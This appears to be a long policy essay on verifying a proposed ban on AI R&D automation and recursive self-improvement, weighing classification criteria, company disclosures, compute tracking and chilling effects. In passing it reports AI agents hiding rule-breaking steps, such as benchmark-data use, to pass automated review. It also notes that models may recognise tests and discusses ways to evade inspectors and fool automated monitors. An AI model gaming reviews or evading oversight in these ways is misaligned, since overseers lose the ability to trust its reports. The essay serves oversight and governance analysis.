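A ban might cover methods that improve general-purpose AI and leave specialised work alone, as the draft agreement does. This criterion seems to lead to the right decision in two cases. A monitor would set aside most of the methods that Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents found, because each one reduces a particular bad habit. The researchers aimed to leave general ability unchanged, and threw out any method that clearly lowered the model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. The monitor would look closely at AlphaEvolve, because it works on almost any problem that a program can score and has already made a general-purpose model cheaper to train.

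However, the alignment agents' methods are less important than the system that found them, which raises whatever score it is given. If somebody replaced the tests for deception with tests of mathematics or coding, the same agents could search for ways to make a model more capable. The researchers' rules would forbid some shortcuts, such as training on a stronger model's answers, but anyone else could drop those rules. A monitor therefore has to decide whether to judge the results or the system, because the two judgements conflict.

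The criterion also covers ordinary software. Zhang and colleagues show that the features their agents invented helped other models and worked on other tasks. That makes the features general, but a ban should not target a better way to edit files.

Distributed training research is even harder to classify. A method that reduces the data exchanged between sites helps universities pool their old chips, but it also helps a developer who wants to train a large model where inspectors will not look. The draft agreement covers distributed training that lets developers avoid monitored facilities. Reviewers can't tell from the paper introducing a method whether it will be used that way, because that depends on who uses it and where.

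Only about 20 of the 700 nanochat experiments produced changes that transferred, so a more practical version of the criterion may be to ask whether the authors showed that a method works on models other than the one they developed it on. The answer is usually in the paper. This test would have cleared most of the nanochat results and left a short list worth reading.

### What the authors release

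A monitor could instead ask what a reader can do after downloading everything released with a paper. This works well on the Darwin Gödel Machine, which no other criterion would have prompted a reviewer to revisit. Zhang and colleagues published their code, and the agent can run on different language models. Most of their experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since far surpassed. Someone who downloads the code today can run it on one of those newer models, so the release may matter more now than it did in 2025.

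But the criterion penalises openness. Chen, Wen and Kirchner published their code and benchmarks, which lets others check the work. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), Anthropic announced in September that Claude was leading 26 percent of its model research and development, by which the company meant that Claude could complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. Anthropic released nothing with the announcement that a reader could run. A monitor who went by releases would flag the small academic-style study and overlook Anthropic's announcement, although the latter describes AI doing research on far more powerful models.

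Judging research by the code and models it releases also misses the ideas it describes. A competent engineer can often rebuild a training method from a page of description, so a paper without code may reveal nearly as much as one with it. This criterion is most reliable for trained models, which few people could recreate from a description.

### RAND's finding and Ball's two kinds of recursion

Some authors have tried to draw the line by asking how much of the work the AI does. In their RAND paper of October 2026, Sarma and colleagues introduce a taxonomy of activity relevant to recursive self-improvement. They conclude that no disclosed system had set its own research agenda or designed its own successor. A monitor could check any paper for these two things.

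Dean Ball, the OpenAI employee who writes Hyperdimensional, would apply the distinction described earlier between weak recursion, in which AI only helps to build its successor, and strong recursion, in which AI plans and builds it alone. Ball tests the distinction on METR's assessment of Anthropic, which measured progress on well-specified tasks. Ball suspects that human researchers usually specify those tasks, working towards objectives that managers and executives have set, and therefore calls the acceleration weak recursion.

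Chen, Wang and Qu offer a third approach, which focuses on how changes are judged to be improvements. In what they call bounded self-refinement, a fixed external standard, such as a test suite or a proof checker, determines whether a change is an improvement. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, the system also changes that standard or the process by which it improves. They also record whether a person reviews each change, audits only the outcomes, or is absent.

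The table applies all three approaches, taken literally, to the published work described above.

| Published work | Sets its agenda or designs its successor? (Sarma and colleagues) | Weak or strong? (Hyperdimensional) | Fixed outside yardstick? (Chen, Wang and Qu) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication tests | No | Neither | Does not apply |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Yes, if a new agent counts as a successor | Weak, since people chose the tests | Yes |
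| AlphaEvolve | No | Weak | Yes |
| Automated alignment researchers | Partly, since they choose the methods but not the problems | Weak | Yes |
| A-Evolve-Training | Partly, since it chose data and recipes for weeks | Weak, since people set the objective | Mostly |

The approaches give the same result for AlphaEvolve. It is a powerful tool, but people decide what to use it on. None of the approaches helps identify replication, because a system does not improve by copying itself, so a monitor checking a ban on replication would need a separate test.

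They disagree most about the Darwin Gödel Machine. Each agent decides which feature to add and then writes the next agent's code, which sounds a lot like designing a successor. But Sarma and colleagues published their conclusion more than a year after the experiment, so by "successor" they presumably mean a new model. Ball's definition also seems to fit at first, since the agent both plans and executes the change. But Ball also asks who specified the goal, and people did that when they chose the benchmarks. So whether this work counts as prohibited depends on what "successor" means and how far back a reader traces the plan.

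For the alignment agents, the two questions drawn from RAND's conclusion are more sensitive than Ball's distinction. The agents did as well with their own research directions as with directions from experienced people, which is a modest step towards setting an agenda. Under Ball's distinction, this would not count as long as people picked the failures and the benchmarks. Neither approach would count the agents as improving themselves, because they trained other models and stayed the same. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) makes the same point about automated research in general, that such systems improve what they produce without making the research process more efficient.

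One part of the study comes closer to prohibited research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also used agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, so one Anthropic model was helping to train another. With only around 2,400 training examples, the trained model scored close to the released model on the ten failures. People still chose the ten failures, and the researchers warn that scores on them reveal little about the model's overall alignment, but most readers would find it harder to call this work routine than the work on small open models.

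A-Evolve-Training is the hardest to classify. The system detected that its development score was reaching record highs while its results on the outside target stayed flat. It then changed its search policy so that a high development score counted against a candidate. Chen, Wang and Qu regard this as an important capability, since a system that can detect a corrupted signal can improve for longer without help. They also note that people set its objective and the range of things it could try. Under Ball's distinction this is weak recursion, but that label seems too lenient for a system that worked without a person for weeks and changed how it judged its own progress.

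Ball's question also becomes less useful as prompts become vaguer, because the system does more of the planning while a person still formally specifies the task. Claude's work at Anthropic counts as weak recursion because a person wrote the high-level prompts, and by the same test, so would work done from the prompt "make the next model better."

All three approaches rely on a careful reader, and even specialists make sorting errors. Chen, Wang and Qu classified their papers with keyword rules and manual corrections. The rules moved 89 of the original 871 papers out of the category their search had put them in, and about one in seven of the papers they added later turned out to be peripheral. Only one person made the corrections, so nobody knows how often two readers would agree.

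### The argument that no line can work

Critics of research bans make several separate points that together form an argument against any line:

1. The skills that make AI agents useful are the ones that make them dangerous.
2. Nobody agrees on what the prohibited activity is.
3. Research moves from permitted to prohibited gradually.
4. The facts that would settle a difficult case are not in the published paper.

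According to this argument, if all this is true, any rule will either catch a great deal of harmless and protective research or miss the dangerous work.

Benign and prohibited research require overlapping skills, which is a reason not to ban the skills themselves. A rule can instead forbid specific acts, such as letting an agent copy itself onto computers without permission, or having a system train its own more capable replacement with nobody approving the result. Programmers who make agents better at fixing bugs have done neither. The drawback of forbidding only acts is that by the time somebody commits one, the research that made it possible will be public. For related reasons, Scher and colleagues wanted their draft to restrict research as well as training.

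The disagreement over definitions goes well beyond OpenAI's broad use of "recursive self-improvement", described earlier. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) collects older definitions, including Eliezer Yudkowsky's from 2007 of "seed AI" as a system designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. That would cover the Darwin Gödel Machine, which was designed to modify itself, but not AlphaEvolve, which has probably done more for AI development. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how some observers see an early feedback loop in the same AI-assisted research that others see as fairly mundane use of tools.

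A rule can be useful even if some cases are unclear, and courts already apply words like "reasonable". Almost everyone would agree that a ban on recursive self-improvement should cover a system that trains ever more capable general-purpose models, rewrites its own tests of success and has no human oversight. At the other end, Bucknall and colleagues conclude that research on verification and shared safety protocols may be especially suitable for cooperation between rivals, since it carries less risk of advancing dangerous capabilities or leaking secrets. Testing in an isolated environment whether an existing public model can replicate itself should also be clearly permitted.

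The size of the grey area matters more than its existence. Chen, Wang and Qu found that nearly all of the papers they surveyed describe bounded self-refinement in which people still audit the outcomes, and that closed loops were rare. Most published work on self-improvement is therefore currently far from the core of any sensible ban, which strengthens the reply that a ban can have a clear core despite its grey area. This may not last, because about 74 percent of the papers date from 2026 and the experiments that people most want to classify are among the newest.

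A more serious difficulty is that permitted work can become prohibited gradually. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Los Angeles Times that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. Because developers can hand over decisions to models gradually, no particular share of AI-led research, whether 26 percent or 60 percent, would mark the point where the work becomes prohibited. A numerical limit would also bring back the specification problem that Field and colleagues describe.

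The draft agreement's Research Controls division would give rulings on request, which would help with this. A team planning a study like Chen, Wen and Kirchner's could ask in advance whether its agents may train models against safety benchmarks. The division might agree on condition that people choose the benchmarks, the agents cannot alter them, and the target models stay below a certain size. Readers could later check these conditions in the paper. If the division published its rulings, monitors could use them as precedents, and the grey area would gradually shrink.

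The agents would work too fast for an office of experts to rule on each method. They overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, and they tried about 150 methods for each failure. The office would have to approve whole research programmes instead, and a programme can change direction after approval, especially when agents choose the next experiment. Researchers would also have to explain unpublished ideas to an international body, which companies would be reluctant to allow.

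The best objection to relying on monitoring is that published papers lack the facts needed to tell benign research from prohibited research. To apply the distinctions above, a reader has to know who chose the question, who approved each change and whether anyone could have stopped the system. A monitor would also need to know how much of its research each frontier lab has automated, how much computing it gives to experiments directed by AI, and how much of its new models' improvement is due to ideas that came from AI. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on any of these.

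Authors could supply some of this themselves. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who describes a system as improving itself autonomously must specify how much humans are involved and where. It also warns that recursive improvement can come from a group of agents, people and automated tests, not only from one AI rewriting itself. Conferences could require a short statement on these points, just as many already require one on ethics. The work on alignment agents shows that automated projects can keep unusually good records. Each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before it saw any result, and another AI compared the paper with the code and rejected the paper if the two did not match.

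Such records still need checking. Chen, Wen and Kirchner examined 1,601 of the agents' attempts and excluded 2.4 percent, or about 38, for cheating. In some cases the agent had hidden a step that broke the rules, such as using benchmark data, so that the automated review would approve the method. A statement an agent drafts about its own independence would be poor evidence, and a careless author might sign it without noticing.

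### Regulating scale or release

Since a study's topic is a poor guide to whether it is prohibited, governments could instead limit the amount of computing it uses, which is easier to measure. This is the most popular alternative, but it would have missed much of the work discussed here. Half an hour on one H200 chip comes to about 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, thousands of times below the lower training threshold in the draft agreement, and even 1,600 such runs would total less than a third of it. Training thresholds also do not count the computing used to run the agents, which may be most of the computing in automated research. A limit on scale would restrict the most powerful models but would not stop the methods from spreading.

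Rules on release are also easy to check, since releases are public. They would suit downloadable models, which developers cannot recall. However, they would do little about a company that uses its best agents internally for months, and AI R&D automation is furthest advanced in internal use. Two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require large developers to document how they assess catastrophic risks, including those from using their own models internally.

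Ball favours building on laws of this kind. In an earlier Hyperdimensional post, *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (February 2026), Ball doubts that officials could write good technical standards now and expects that trying would probably make safety worse. Ball objects that the two state laws provide no way to verify that companies follow their own plans, and compares this to requiring companies to publish accounts that nobody audits. Ball would fill the gap with private auditors under public oversight. Fist and colleagues would similarly limit intervention to AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, whatever the topic.

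These alternatives fit the evidence better than a ban by topic. An auditor inside a company can find out who set an agent's goals and who approved its changes, facts that a reader of papers usually lacks. The alternatives do less about small groups outside the large companies, which neither law covers and no auditor visits. A published paper may be the only evidence about those groups, and a monitor would still need some version of the clear core to judge it.

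## What the public record leaves out

A paper can be evidence about a small research group only if the group publishes it. The main objection to monitoring published research is that people who break a ban know their work is illegal and won't publish it, because publishing would expose them to punishment. A monitor who reads every new paper would then see only lawful research.

Each premise of this argument is false for some violators. Some will not know they have broken the rule. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues restricts research that would "materially advance" progress toward superintelligence, and a team could misjudge whether its work qualifies and publish as usual. The invented team in Dublin and Singapore might have made this mistake by counting 50 nights of training as 50 separate runs. A monitor could well find honest mistakes more often than any other kind of breach.

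Researchers in a country outside the agreement could publish work on prohibited capabilities openly, because they would not risk punishment. Their papers would not show a breach, since the agreement would not bind their government, but member states could learn from them how far the work had gone.

The last premise, that violators want to stay hidden, is false of the "non-covert rulebreakers" whom Scher thinks monitoring might catch. Someone who thinks the ban is unjust may want to break it publicly in protest. Start-up founders may need to tell investors what they have built to raise money.

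A well-organised secret project would not publish its work, because its members know the rule, fear exposure and don't need an audience. The value of monitoring publications therefore depends on who breaks the ban.

### Three kinds of violator

Scher considers secret state projects, established AI organisations, and rogue academics and other researchers with few resources.

Monitoring publications works least well against a secret state project. Scher has in mind something like the Manhattan Project, with excellent security and perhaps data centres unknown to inspectors. Renda and colleagues describe the same problem in nuclear safeguards, where open sources matter more for undeclared activities than for declared ones but may also be least reliable there. A state can control what its scientists publish or give a civilian explanation for their work. It can also rely on well-documented processes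 run by industrial staff, who have little reason to write papers.

Few people have the skills to advance the frontier, so intelligence agencies looking for a secret project could still use papers from before the ban to work out who might be in it.

Established organisations such as OpenAI, DeepSeek and Prime Intellect are highly competent and generally obey the law. They would probably have to declare themselves to the verification authorities and accept inspections, so public documents would supplement those sources. A monitor could compare a company's system cards and job advertisements with what it had told inspectors. Under one of Scher's mechanisms, the authorities would also review papers on controlled research before publication. A paper that appeared without this review would stand out even if its contents were harmless.

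If rogue researchers make any progress, Scher expects it to come slowly from many contributors or through a new approach to AI. Monitoring is most useful against the slow route, because strangers who build on each other's work have to share their methods, and methods that reach enough contributors will probably reach a monitor too. A breakthrough by one small group would be much harder to spot, because the group would not need outside help and might publish nothing until it had finished.

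Monitoring works best against the violators who are likely to progress most slowly. This becomes less reassuring as AI agents improve, because a small group with capable agents could do without many of the collaborators who would otherwise make its work hard to hide.

### When silence is evidence

If violators stop publishing, a monitor might notice. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov is known for drawing a conclusion from missing papers. In 1940, he and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered spontaneous fission, in which uranium nuclei split without a neutron striking them. Germany invaded the Soviet Union the following year, Soviet uranium research stalled, and Flerov trained as an air force engineer.

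According to the usual account in histories of the Soviet bomb, Flerov went to a university library in early 1942 to look for foreign responses to the discovery of spontaneous fission and found none. Papers on fission had disappeared from American journals, and so had the names of the leading researchers. He concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb.

The Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov*, a short biography, leaves out the journals but describes the letters Flerov wrote in 1942. He first wrote to Igor Kurchatov, who had directed his research, and included pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb. When Kurchatov did not reply, Flerov wrote to Stalin, warning that once the West had a bomb there would be "no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the Soviet work. Nobody knows whether Stalin saw the letter. In 1943, the authorities released Flerov from war duties so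 he could work only on nuclear research.

Flerov was right that the Americans had a secret programme. But he had wanted the Soviet Union to pursue nuclear research since 1940, so he was already inclined to take the silence as evidence of one. The silence could also have had an innocent explanation, since many American physicists had left their usual research to work on radar.

Physicists also began trying to withhold findings before there was much of a project to hide. *Scientists with a secret* (1976), by the historian Spencer Weart in Physics Today, dates the first concerted attempt to hold back findings on chain reactions to the spring of 1939. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, led it. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its results anyway, and the Americans then published theirs. More than a year passed before physicists' self-censorship was fairly complete.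 The United States had still not decided to build a bomb, so anyone who in late 1940 had reasoned as Flerov did would have greatly overestimated the American effort.

The silence was noticeable because physicists had talked so much before it. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) describes four decades of worldwide discussion about releasing the energy of the atom. By 1939, it was "common knowledge" that a hugely destructive bomb had come closer, but most nuclear physicists thought any such weapon was a matter for the next generation.

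When researchers stop publishing on a topic, their silence is evidence of a secret project only if it is more likely with such a project than without one. In practice, they must have published regularly before, and the topic must still be important enough that someone would be working on it. The stop should be sudden, involve groups that don't normally act together, and have no ordinary explanation, such as trade secrets or a law against publishing.

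AI companies that stop publishing for commercial reasons meet the conditions about past publication and importance. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and the industry built on it. But companies have since become more secretive gradually, and for an obvious commercial reason. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and training method, citing competition as well as safety. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind would hold back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. A company in a commercial race would do this whether or not it was also doing prohibited research, so its silence is very weak evidence of a breach.

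A ban would make the absence of papers on restricted topics even less informative, because law-abiding researchers would also stop publishing on them. But most of these researchers would move to other topics and keep publishing, while members of a secret project might stop publishing altogether. A monitor should therefore pay more attention to which researchers have stopped publishing than to which topics have disappeared.

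Tracking which researchers stop publishing would produce many false alarms. Suppose a monitor follows 10,000 researchers, 50 of whom join a secret project. Within a year, 45 of the 50 stop publishing, as do 10 percent of the others, who retire, change careers or join companies that publish little. Only about 4 percent of the roughly 1,040 researchers who stopped would be in the secret project. These numbers are invented, but the share would be low under most plausible assumptions.

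If a dozen co-authors at three universities stopped publishing in the same month, that would be much stronger evidence of secret work than if only one did, since people rarely retire together. They might all have joined a start-up, but that would probably leave a company registration, job advertisements or a funding announcement, which a monitor could look for before drawing any conclusion.

### What frontier companies disclose

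AI companies still publish a great deal, but on average they are becoming less open. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the 2025 edition included new companies and questions.

Outsiders can learn something from the figures that companies publish on how much AI speeds up their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's engineers each contributed about eight times as much code per day as in earlier years. Anthropic warns that this figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

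Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used the figure to estimate how much more a researcher at Anthropic gets done in total. Coding is only part of research, so eight times as much code does not make a researcher eight times as productive. But assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output in every standard economic model Kwa tried. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree. The estimate is also for individual researchers, whose output can double without doubling the speed at which the company's models improve.

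Four months later, METR's study of Anthropic allowed a comparison of the public record with internal data. Anthropic had reported a speed-up in progress of 1.5 times or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and of 1.7 times in the card for Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, because it also counted unreleased models. A reader of the system cards would therefore have had a roughly correct figure.

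METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, on his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz had praised the same document for revealing a lot of information, some of it alarming, that Anthropic did not have to disclose. These judgements are compatible, since a long and unusually candid report can still understate one important quantity.

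Outsiders also could not have tested the models behind METR's higher figure. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026, and another from 2022 that Anthropic never released. On average, employees who used the most capable new model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence, but a monitor who looked only at released models would not have known to ask about the unreleased ones.

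The list of data that METR received, which thezvi quotes, is a good guide to what the public record lacks. It includes:

- scores for unreleased models
- the history of efficiency gains in training
- the computing power devoted to different kinds of work
- spending on AI agents over time
- internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously

METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information that it considered too sensitive.

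In return for this access, Anthropic could remove anything non-public from METR's roughly 100-page report. The cuts included METR's analysis of what might slow further progress. METR could still describe its access and state which findings depended on the missing material. Infobae reports that METR admits the public must trust METR's judgement more than is ideal. METR's earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report had similar limits. It drew on a non-public supplement and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version.

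ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but called the details commercially sensitive. The company also said the details could help rivals go faster, and that reason deserves to be taken seriously. Under a ban on AI R&D automation, governments would also want to keep such details from spreading, so the evidence that would best reveal a breach often should not be published.

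That argument does not apply to simple totals, such as how much AI research AI systems do. Sarma and colleagues found that nobody reports this systematically. METR's list shows that Anthropic already collects data relevant to such questions. A law could require companies to report the totals in a standard form without revealing any training methods.

Securities law already makes companies disclose some things they might prefer to keep quiet, because misleading investors can bring penalties. Anthropic warned in a stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had read the METR report and Anthropic's policy, thought the company had probably already crossed that threshold.

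Secrecy about the pace of progress also makes it harder for companies to slow down together. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic would slow or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Nobody could verify that from the public record while companies keep the best evidence of their speed private.

### Experiments too small to track

Even a secret project has to test its ideas on computers, so governments could look for the chips instead of the papers. The estimate Scher cites, that about half of the innovations behind two leading models needed less than eight H100s, comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Barnett, who like Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, catalogued 36 innovations in pretraining, the main stage of training, that went into Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors.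 For each one, Barnett used the original paper to add up the computing for every model the researchers trained and to estimate their hardware capacity.

Training the transformer took about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP on one machine with eight P100 chips, which together had less than a tenth of the capacity of a single H100. Eight H100s at full speed could repeat the arithmetic in under an hour and a half.

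About a quarter of the innovations took negligible total computing, because they were faster ways to do the same calculation, which researchers could check without training a whole model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, a method for spreading the training of a large model across many chips, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

Capping total computing at the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would also have ruled out only about half of the innovations. Barnett concludes that limits on computing alone are unlikely to slow progress in algorithms dramatically. The draft agreement would let people own up to 16 H100s without monitoring, so about half of these innovations, or more, could have come from hardware that inspectors would not see.

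Barnett's figures could be too low or too high. They leave out failed experiments, which never reached a paper, and much of the later work needed to show that a method still helps in large models. They also exclude closed models and everything after pretraining. But these researchers had plenty of chips. If governments limited the supply, researchers would run smaller tests, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for methods that need less computing.

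The typical experiment is growing quickly. Among innovations that took significant computing, the total computing used rose about 2.5-fold a year, and hardware capacity about doubled each year. If this continued, the median innovation in 2028 would need the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s, which would be much easier to track. But a ban would probably break the trend, since anyone trying to avoid inspectors would have a strong reason to keep experiments small.

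Better methods can also make up for a shortage of chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3, whose developers reported using 2.8 million chip-hours, with a version of Llama 3.1 that took 30.8 million hours on better chips and performed about as well or worse. Some observers doubt DeepSeek's figure, but if it is even roughly right, a government that tracked only large training runs would miss much of what makes models better.

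Barnett could do the study only because inventors had described their work and two developers had explained which methods they used. But a violator with eight chips loses little by not publishing. An unpublished experiment of that size may leave no public record, and it may not need a data centre large enough to notice.

A method that works on eight chips may fail in a large model, so a violator would later need to test it at scale. That takes more hardware, which inspectors have a better chance of finding.

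### Methods that cover the gaps

Other verification methods could cover much of what public documents miss, although each has weaknesses of its own.

| What the public record misses | Methods that could find it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Secret state projects | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews | Somebody has to know about the project and reveal it |
| Unpublished research at known companies | Resident auditors, automated code review, registered research plans | Inspectors must be sure that they see all the code |
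| Unreleased models | Outside testing before release | Developers must hand over the model, and it may recognise the test |
| Large secret training runs | Chip tracking, data-centre inspections | Developers can spread a run across many small sites |
| Small secret experiments | Checks for new methods in later, larger training runs | The method may never reach a monitored data centre |

Whistleblowers on secret projects would need a safe way to report and a good reason to take the risk. Scher would model this on a US programme for reporting securities fraud, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the money that regulators collect and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to an informant's whole family. International inspectors might then search the suspected site and could find records there, because researchers benefit from writing down their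 ideas and results. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets countries request short-notice inspections that the inspected country cannot refuse, but no country has ever requested one.

Verification authorities could station full-time auditors inside known companies, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. AI could also read a company's code and experiment logs and report to inspectors only whether it had found signs of restricted research. This would partly address Anthropic's concern about helping rivals go faster, because neither the public nor the inspectors would see the method. It would be hard to make sure that all code goes through the review and that nobody can fool the AI.

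*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends monitoring large training runs by tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Very few firms make the chips, and distributed training may let many sites share one training run. If governments allowed it, inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras. Chips that report their location would be less intrusive but need better protection against tampering. Scher and Thiergart warn that most of the mechanisms they examined need years of development.

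The most promising check on small experiments is to look for their results in later training runs. Inspectors would review the code for runs in monitored data centres and look for relevant methods that were not already known. Published research would be useful even if no violator published, because inspectors need a record of the methods that existed before the ban. A monitor could build a dated catalogue of them, much as Barnett did on a small scale. The check would still miss methods both discovered and used in secret data centres.

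Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and automating AI R&D would make it worse. A secret project now needs skilled people as well as chips, and any of those people might talk. Once AI systems can do the research, the project will need mainly computing power, and fewer people could report it.

Governments could respond by monitoring requests to AI models for signs of restricted research. Running a model takes relatively few chips, so this monitoring would give strong assurance only if it covered nearly every relevant cluster. Scher and Thiergart also suggest designing AI systems to refuse to violate international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for 2024 models after a few years of work, but may be extremely difficult for much more capable ones. A secret project that trained its own models would have no reason to make them refuse.

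## Chilling effects on open publication

Under a ban, members of secret projects might stop publishing, but so might researchers whose work is entirely lawful, if they think a monitor could mistake it for something prohibited. This is a chilling effect, in which people abandon or hide lawful activity because they fear being watched, misjudged or punished. The term comes from American free-speech law. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer gave an early classic account of it in 1978, focusing on rules that deter speech they were never meant to stop.

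A paper can also be missing for reasons that have nothing to do with fear, and each calls for a different response.

| Why the paper does not appear | Example | What would bring it back |
|---|---|---|
| Chilling effect | A university drops a lawful study of AI agents because its lawyers can't tell whether the ban covers it | Confidence that nobody will punish lawful work |
| Publication ban | Authors hold back a prohibited training method, as the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require | A change in the rule |
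| Voluntary restraint | Authors leave out details that could help someone do harm | Evidence that the details are harmless or already known |
| Commercial secrecy | A company keeps an efficient training method from its rivals | Loss of the method's commercial value |

Biology has a well-known case of voluntary restraint. In late 2011, a US advisory board asked two journals to leave the methods out of papers on making H5N1 bird flu spread between mammals. The researchers paused their experiments, the board changed its mind after seeing revised versions, and both papers appeared in 2012. Fear of punishment can't explain much of this restraint, since the board could only give advice.

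The reasons for withholding a paper often overlap. A company lawyer who blocks a paper may mention safety, competition and legal risk in the same email, and an academic who withholds one out of fear may prefer to describe the reason as caution. Outsiders who notice that a paper is missing can rarely tell why.

### Why lawful authors hold back

Suppose that publishing a paper is worth 5 points to its author, in reputation and job prospects, and 100 points to everyone else who could use or criticise it. Suppose also that a monitor wrongly flags 1 percent of lawful papers, as in the earlier screening example, and that a flagged author loses 1,000 points because the university suspends the project and a job offer falls through. The expected loss from publishing is 1 percent of 1,000, or 10 points. This is more than the 5 points the author would gain, so the author does not publish, and everyone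 else loses the 100 points.

The numbers are invented, but they show how three factors together discourage publication. Vague rules raise the chance of a mistake, or at least the author's estimate of it, which is what affects the decision. Severe consequences increase the loss from a mistake. The author bears all of that loss but receives only a small part of the benefit of publishing. If either the chance or the loss were ten times smaller, the expected loss would be 1 point and the author would publish.

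Heavier penalties worsen the chilling effect because they deter lawful authors who might be mistaken for violators, as well as people who mean to break the rule. More accurate monitoring avoids this by lowering the risk for lawful authors without lowering it for violators.

The burden also varies from person to person. In 1977, an employee of the US National Security Agency, writing as a private citizen, warned an engineering society that presenting cryptography papers at an international meeting might break arms export rules. The Stanford cryptographer Martin Hellman was due to attend with two students. Stanford's lawyer worried that a long court case could ruin a young researcher's career and advised Hellman, who had tenure, to present the students' papers. The students stood beside him while he spoke. A student without a senior colleague willing to do this might have stayed at home.

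Schneier on Security's *Chilling Effects of Trump’s War on Free Speech* argues that chilling effects produce conforming speech as well as silence. The essay is about American politics, but AI researchers could respond to monitoring in the same way. They might replace "self-improving agent" with "adaptive software" in their abstracts and leave out the paragraph about where the work could lead. The papers would still appear, but a monitor's searches would find fewer of them.

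### Measured effects

Chilling effects are hard to measure because the evidence is what people did not do. According to Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016), Schauer thought the theory's assumptions about human behaviour were "most likely unprovable".

In June 2013, newspapers began to publish documents about NSA surveillance that Edward Snowden had leaked, and within a few days a very large number of people learned that a government might be watching them. Penney counted views of Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive topics before and after the leaks and analyzed them as an interrupted time series, a method that fits a trend to the months before an event and checks whether the later months depart from it.

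The articles covered 48 topics that the US Department of Homeland Security said it tracked on social media, including al Qaeda and extremism. According to The Next Web (2016), monthly views rose from 2.2 million to 3 million over the 16 months before the leaks, then fell below 2 million. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), a notice from the research group where Penney was a fellow, puts the drop at nearly 30 percent, while The Intercept (2016) puts it at 20 percent. Penney also found a change in the longer-term trend, which suggests that the effect lasted. Because Penney had to allow for the effect of war on interest in these topics, the study is better evidence that people avoided the articles than of how many did.

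*The Surveillance State's First Amendment Problem is No Longer Theoretical*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, cites a similar change in Google searches for sensitive terms in the United States and 40 of its trading partners.

An experiment can rule out other causes more firmly. *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) reports a survey experiment with 5,025 people in Kazakhstan in November 2023. Some respondents received a reminder of government surveillance, some received an assurance of privacy, and the rest received neither. The reminder reduced answers to sensitive questions by about three percentage points, while the assurance made no difference. Daoust Braun et al. (2026) note in a review of research on online communication that the measured effects tend to be small.

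These studies apply only loosely to AI researchers. A reader loses almost nothing by skipping a Wikipedia article, but a researcher who drops a paper can lose months of work, so researchers should be harder to deter. Publishing under their own names, however, should make them easier to deter.

#### Investigations of scientists

The closest precedent for monitoring researchers is the China Initiative, which the US Department of Justice launched in 2018 to counter Chinese economic espionage. It mostly pursued academics of Chinese origin, often because they had not disclosed links with Chinese institutions on grant applications. It openly investigated about 150 academics and prosecuted about two dozen. One was Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose research group had dispersed by the time the government dropped all charges a year after his arrest. According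 to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*, the department announced the end of the programme in February 2022.

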